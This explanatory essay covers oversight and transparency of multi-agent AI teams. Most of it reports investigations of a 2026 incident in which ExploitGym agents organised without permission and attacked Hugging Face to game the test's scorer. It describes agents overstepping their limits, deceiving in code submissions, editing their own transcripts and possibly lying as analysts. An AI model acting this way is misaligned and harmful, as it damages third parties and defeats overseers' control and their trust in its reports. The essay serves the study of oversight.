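People can know that the proof is correct without reading the agents' messages, because another model translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, people must still confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. That is a much smaller job than checking the whole proof, and it doesn't depend on how the agents worked together.

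But Lean can't show where the agents' ideas came from. Two other researchers, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had used OpenAI's models in their own work on closely related problems. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to that work. OpenAI denies that they saw any of it before it was released, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Mathematicians can use the theorem without settling this question, but anyone deciding who deserves credit would need records of what the agents had read and been trained on.

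### Debugging smaller teams

Most developers work with far smaller teams, and even these can be hard to follow. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five people at Microsoft who had built agent teams. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more, which developers saved in one long text file and read afterwards. They wanted to interrupt stuck agents and try out changes, but their tools didn't support this well.

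Epperson and colleagues then built AGDebugger, which saves the state of every agent before each message. A developer can return to an earlier point, edit a message and let the team continue from there. In the renamed-field example, the developer could go back to 10:06, add a message telling B the new name, and see whether the product worked.

Fourteen people tried the tool on a team of five agents that had failed two web-research tasks. They mostly made instructions more specific, simplified tasks or changed the plan. Agents can behave differently each time they run, and the participants often found it difficult to tell whether an edit had made any difference. The log for each task was about 7,000 words long, or half an hour's reading. OpenAI's successful group sent 30,000 times as many messages as this team sent on the longer of its two tasks.

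Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested another debugging tool, XAgen, with eight people. The tool displays a team's log visually, collects experts' judgements and uses a language model to look for errors. Participants found it easier to locate failures and trace them to particular agents or steps. Both studies had too few participants to show how much time such tools save in everyday work.

Some failures come from the software that connects the agents, not from the agents' decisions. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies problems that developers have reported in public projects. In one case, an agent handed a task to a teammate, but the software added the user's message to the chat history only after the handoff, so the teammate received no task. An overseer who read only the agents' reasoning could easily blame one of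 them for the software's ordering error.

### Thirteen early adopters and a catch-22

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) is based on interviews with 13 people at one large technology company who had all built at least a trial version of an agent team and used it in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer.

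The participants disagreed about what transparency should reveal. One always wanted to know what information an agent had when it made a decision, because errors could enter there. This would have exposed B's outdated field name. The same participant also wanted to measure bias in the finished text, though bias is a property of the team's output and may not show how its members coordinated. Another wanted products to list what they can't do as well as what they can. A third thought the display should match the way the agents work, with a scrolling chat for agents that hold a discussion and a flow diagram for agents that follow a business process.

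The "catch-22" in the title comes from a participant who considered transparency essential for businesses to trust and depend on agent teams. But potential customers first want proof that a team works, so transparency isn't their main concern when they decide whether to adopt one. Another participant observed that developers usually don't think about transparency until something goes wrong. By then it may be too late, because they can't recover a trace that the system didn't record.

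The researchers group these views by the people who need the information. Developers need detailed logs and a way to reproduce what happened. Users need a summary, a clear account of the system's limits and evidence that it works. For governance, including audits, organisations need to trace how agents used data and show that they followed the rules. These needs can conflict, because a developer's log may overwhelm a user and a user's summary may leave out details an auditor needs.

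The interviews are better evidence of what developers want than of what users and auditors need. The participants used their own systems, but they had also built them, and the study didn't interview auditors as a separate group. All 13 worked for the same company, so people in hospitals or banks might have had different priorities.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to stop the system. For listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, they moved the date from 2 August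 2027 to 2 August 2028. The two articles refer to an "AI system" and don't mention teams of agents. A team sold as one product could count as one system, but neither article explicitly requires its logs to show which agent relied on another's work. Teams that write browsers or prove theorems would generally not count as high-risk.

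## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI built their large teams on purpose. In July 2026, a large team formed at OpenAI without anyone intending it.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and closed environment, and none had permission to contact the others. But about 1,200 found one another on an unapproved message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to parts of its systems. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

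These figures come from an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how hard it was to find out.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour earlier without understanding what they meant. According to OpenAI's technical report, a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found such a board again and advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board. After Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found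 evidence that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring wasn't running during these tests. OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring, so the result doesn't show that it would have detected a new kind of behaviour in time.

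### An organisation nobody designed

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked whether others had any ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the new agent became the main one assigning work on the board.

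Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others, as contractors do in Smith's protocol. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. It acted partly as an orchestrator, but most assignments came from other agents, and different agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

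The agents also developed conventions for sharing resources. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" had the sole right to change an item. These conventions resembled locks, but nothing enforced them.

The agents' conventions sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file that agent B owned disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but wasn't allowed to restore it. D looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D. In other cases, the conventions failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed its team's shared code despite a HOLD. OpenAI describes agents that ignored requests to pause while their work blocked another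 group's.

It was often unclear who had authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, although neither had the right to give it. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages so that others could verify the sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

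The agents also duplicated work. The main assigner mentioned "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning. Two agents apparently invented personal inboxes independently. Nobody wrote to the first, but the second, about five hours later, attracted messages, and the idea spread.

Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's messages and files by type. About half of those posted between 7 and 13 July shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Holds, vetoes, assignments and similar messages made up only 5%. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers sorted mainly by how a message began, and some assignments began like replies.

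The agents on this board mostly shared information freely, unlike several of the models in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game. Some even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the other agents. OpenAI believes that they had generalised from training in which collaboration helped. Selection may also partly explain the sharing, since an agent that was not inclined to collaborate had little reason to stay on the board.

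Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that a single agent could not have reached, even with a long run. But the agents never found a general way to fool the test's scorer, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They had no single agent with the same amount of computation to compare the group with.

### Turning the records into a history

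The investigation is a rare test of whether people can understand a large team afterwards. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had two main sources:

- a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the main board, most of them fragments of about 6,000 files, along with about 63,000 ordinary messages
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

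The two sources were hard to combine because senders chose the names on their messages, so a name didn't prove who had written a message. The investigators had AI analysts search the transcripts for the action that produced a given message. They also had a model pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read, and matched the two sets. This showed who had influenced whom, and in what context.

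The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. The investigators filled the gap with moments at which an agent happened to see the time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date. If an agent saw the time t₀ and then, n entries later, the time t₁, they estimated the time of the k-th entry in between as

t₀ + (k / n) · (t₁ − t₀)

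If an agent saw the time 10:00 and then, 40 entries later, 10:20, the tenth entry would get the time 10:05. This estimate is wrong if one of the earlier entries was a command that took fifteen minutes to run.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 estimates, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster. Where they were sparse, the errors could be much larger, and the worst was about nine hours. Even a five-minute error could reverse the apparent order of the two key events in the renamed-field case, so matched messages are safer evidence of which came first.

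### How complete was the picture?

The investigators checked their coverage by picking 100 of the board's ordinary messages at random and trying to trace each one. They found the exact action behind 93. They found the agent but not the action for another six, and neither for the last one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the share traceable to an exact action could reasonably be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

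Without this check, the investigators could have been badly misled. On their second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion and which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, and they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was a phase of some large project. On the third visit, with a nearly complete set of transcripts, they learned that it was part of the main assigner's name. Someone who reads only transcripts found by searching for suspicious actions can therefore fail to recognise the chief organiser.

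The reconstruction still had gaps. A sample from the main board couldn't show what agents communicated elsewhere. Restarts of the agents' environments had erased records of some activity, and some transcripts stopped too early. The investigators also found that agents had made small changes to their own records in about 7% of the transcripts.

The investigation was also less free than an official inquiry would be. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

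### Using agents to understand agents

Most of the board's messages were in clipped English that people could read, but they often assumed so much context that an outsider couldn't interpret them. Other agents seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents running the same model on similar tasks may already have shared that context.

There was also far too much to read, with many transcripts running to several million tokens. Even at one million each, reading all 1,300 would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of subagents. Their work used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript.

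The investigators were now overseeing a second team of agents, and they had trouble following its work too. The team produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand and didn't always emphasise the most important findings. One of its analysts left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also scanned all the transcripts for team structures, but didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis.

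The analysts also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues worry that such summaries made the agents seem better intentioned, or better coordinated, than they were. The researchers also could not rule out that the analysts had lied, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident.

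The findings on the number of participants, the growth of the board and the links between particular messages and agents rest on large amounts of data, and the investigators tested several of their methods. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", which undersells it. Claims about how impressive or well meant the agents' behaviour was depend much more on the analysts' judgement. Wijk and colleagues believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

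The investigators also couldn't explain why many agents, including all the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. They suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs, but don't know what. Automatic searches for one decisive step would be of limited help with a history like this, because hundreds of agents built on each other's work.

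### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI's technical report explains the attack as cheating, with the agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. The investigators also consider it cheating, but conclude that most of the agents wanted information from Hugging Face about how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

An ExploitGym agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents worked for days under the same mistaken assumption.

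To study the agents' motives, an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. It could give each agent more than one label.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
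| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels can't settle the dispute. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two labels. When the analyst had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. But the two overlap, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the labels don't measure how much each reason mattered. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes two-thirds of the new attackers as motivated by power-seeking, which is a lot to infer from 66 agents' interest in infrastructure or credentials.

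The timing is better evidence. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents could already produce any flag when they attacked, and had spent nearly all their effort since gaining that ability on the scorer. OpenAI's companion post calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", but also reports that most agents already had the right flag and that many carried on because of the scorer they imagined. A search for flags therefore can't explain the attack. Some agents might still have wanted a worked solution that used the intended flaw, although many were convinced that their task had none. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

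Several kinds of evidence could narrow this down further:

- **What the agents did with the data they took.** Agents that wanted solutions should have searched for their own tasks and stopped when they found an answer. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer should have looked for its code. Interest in Hugging Face did fall when the agents found nothing useful about the scorer, but so many agents stopped running at the same time that the drop proves little.
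- **The exact instructions.** Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published them. Wijk and colleagues report that they told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The wording could show how far the agents' concern with the scorer came from OpenAI itself.
- **A second reading by people.** Readers who didn't know the analyst's verdicts could label a sample of transcripts, keeping flags, worked solutions and information about the scorer apart. They would still be relying on written reasoning, which may leave out what actually drove an action.
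- **An experiment.** Researchers could run the test again in a secure copy, with agents that already have their flags, and tell half of them that only the flag counts. If the investigators are right, most of those agents should submit and stop. If the agents mainly want worked solutions, they should keep looking.

The experiment would be the most convincing, but OpenAI has locked away the research model behind most of the activity, and the investigators could not query it. GPT-5.6 Sol is available, but it accounted for only a small share of the agents.

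For the agents that joined on 11 July, the evidence favours the investigators' explanation. OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier stages better, since agents were already asking on 8 July for material about the test that Hugging Face hosted. The agents may never have shared a single motive. A leading coordinator of the attack hoped that logs from earlier runs might contain something new, although another agent had already searched related records and found nothing. Others joined because an agent had assigned them work. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a reasonable reading of the agents' actions doesn't prove they had human-like motives.

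The answer affects what overseers should change. Better protection for answer keys would help against agents that are looking for answers, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had them and were worried about the scorer. Telling those agents how they would be scored, or giving them a way to report an impossible task, might have done more.

### How far the case resembles ordinary teams

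OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". It combined impossible tasks, an unusually persistent model, very large budgets and reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses for its products cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is somewhat reassuring about attacks, but OpenAI doesn't report whether the same measures also made agents less likely to organise without permission.

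The incident shows that agents with separate tasks can form a working organisation that nobody designed, with its own delegation and rules. An overseer who watches only the teams that people have set up could miss one like it. The incident doesn't show how often this happens, or how a typical agent would respond to such a group. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, but tens of thousands of agents had started the test, and most never took part in the board. Some that found it refused to help.

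The incident was harder to investigate than an ordinary one because the agents made up their own names and message formats, so the investigators spent much of their effort working out who had written what, and when. The designer of an approved team could avoid much of this work by recording the sender, readers and time of every message from the start. In other ways the investigation was easier than usual, because the investigators had the agents' raw reasoning, help from nine OpenAI researchers, and more computing power than most auditors could afford. Even so, their findings appeared six weeks after the attack ended, far too late for an operator to act on them. Leech and Fraser report that one investigator expects such incidents to become harder to understand.
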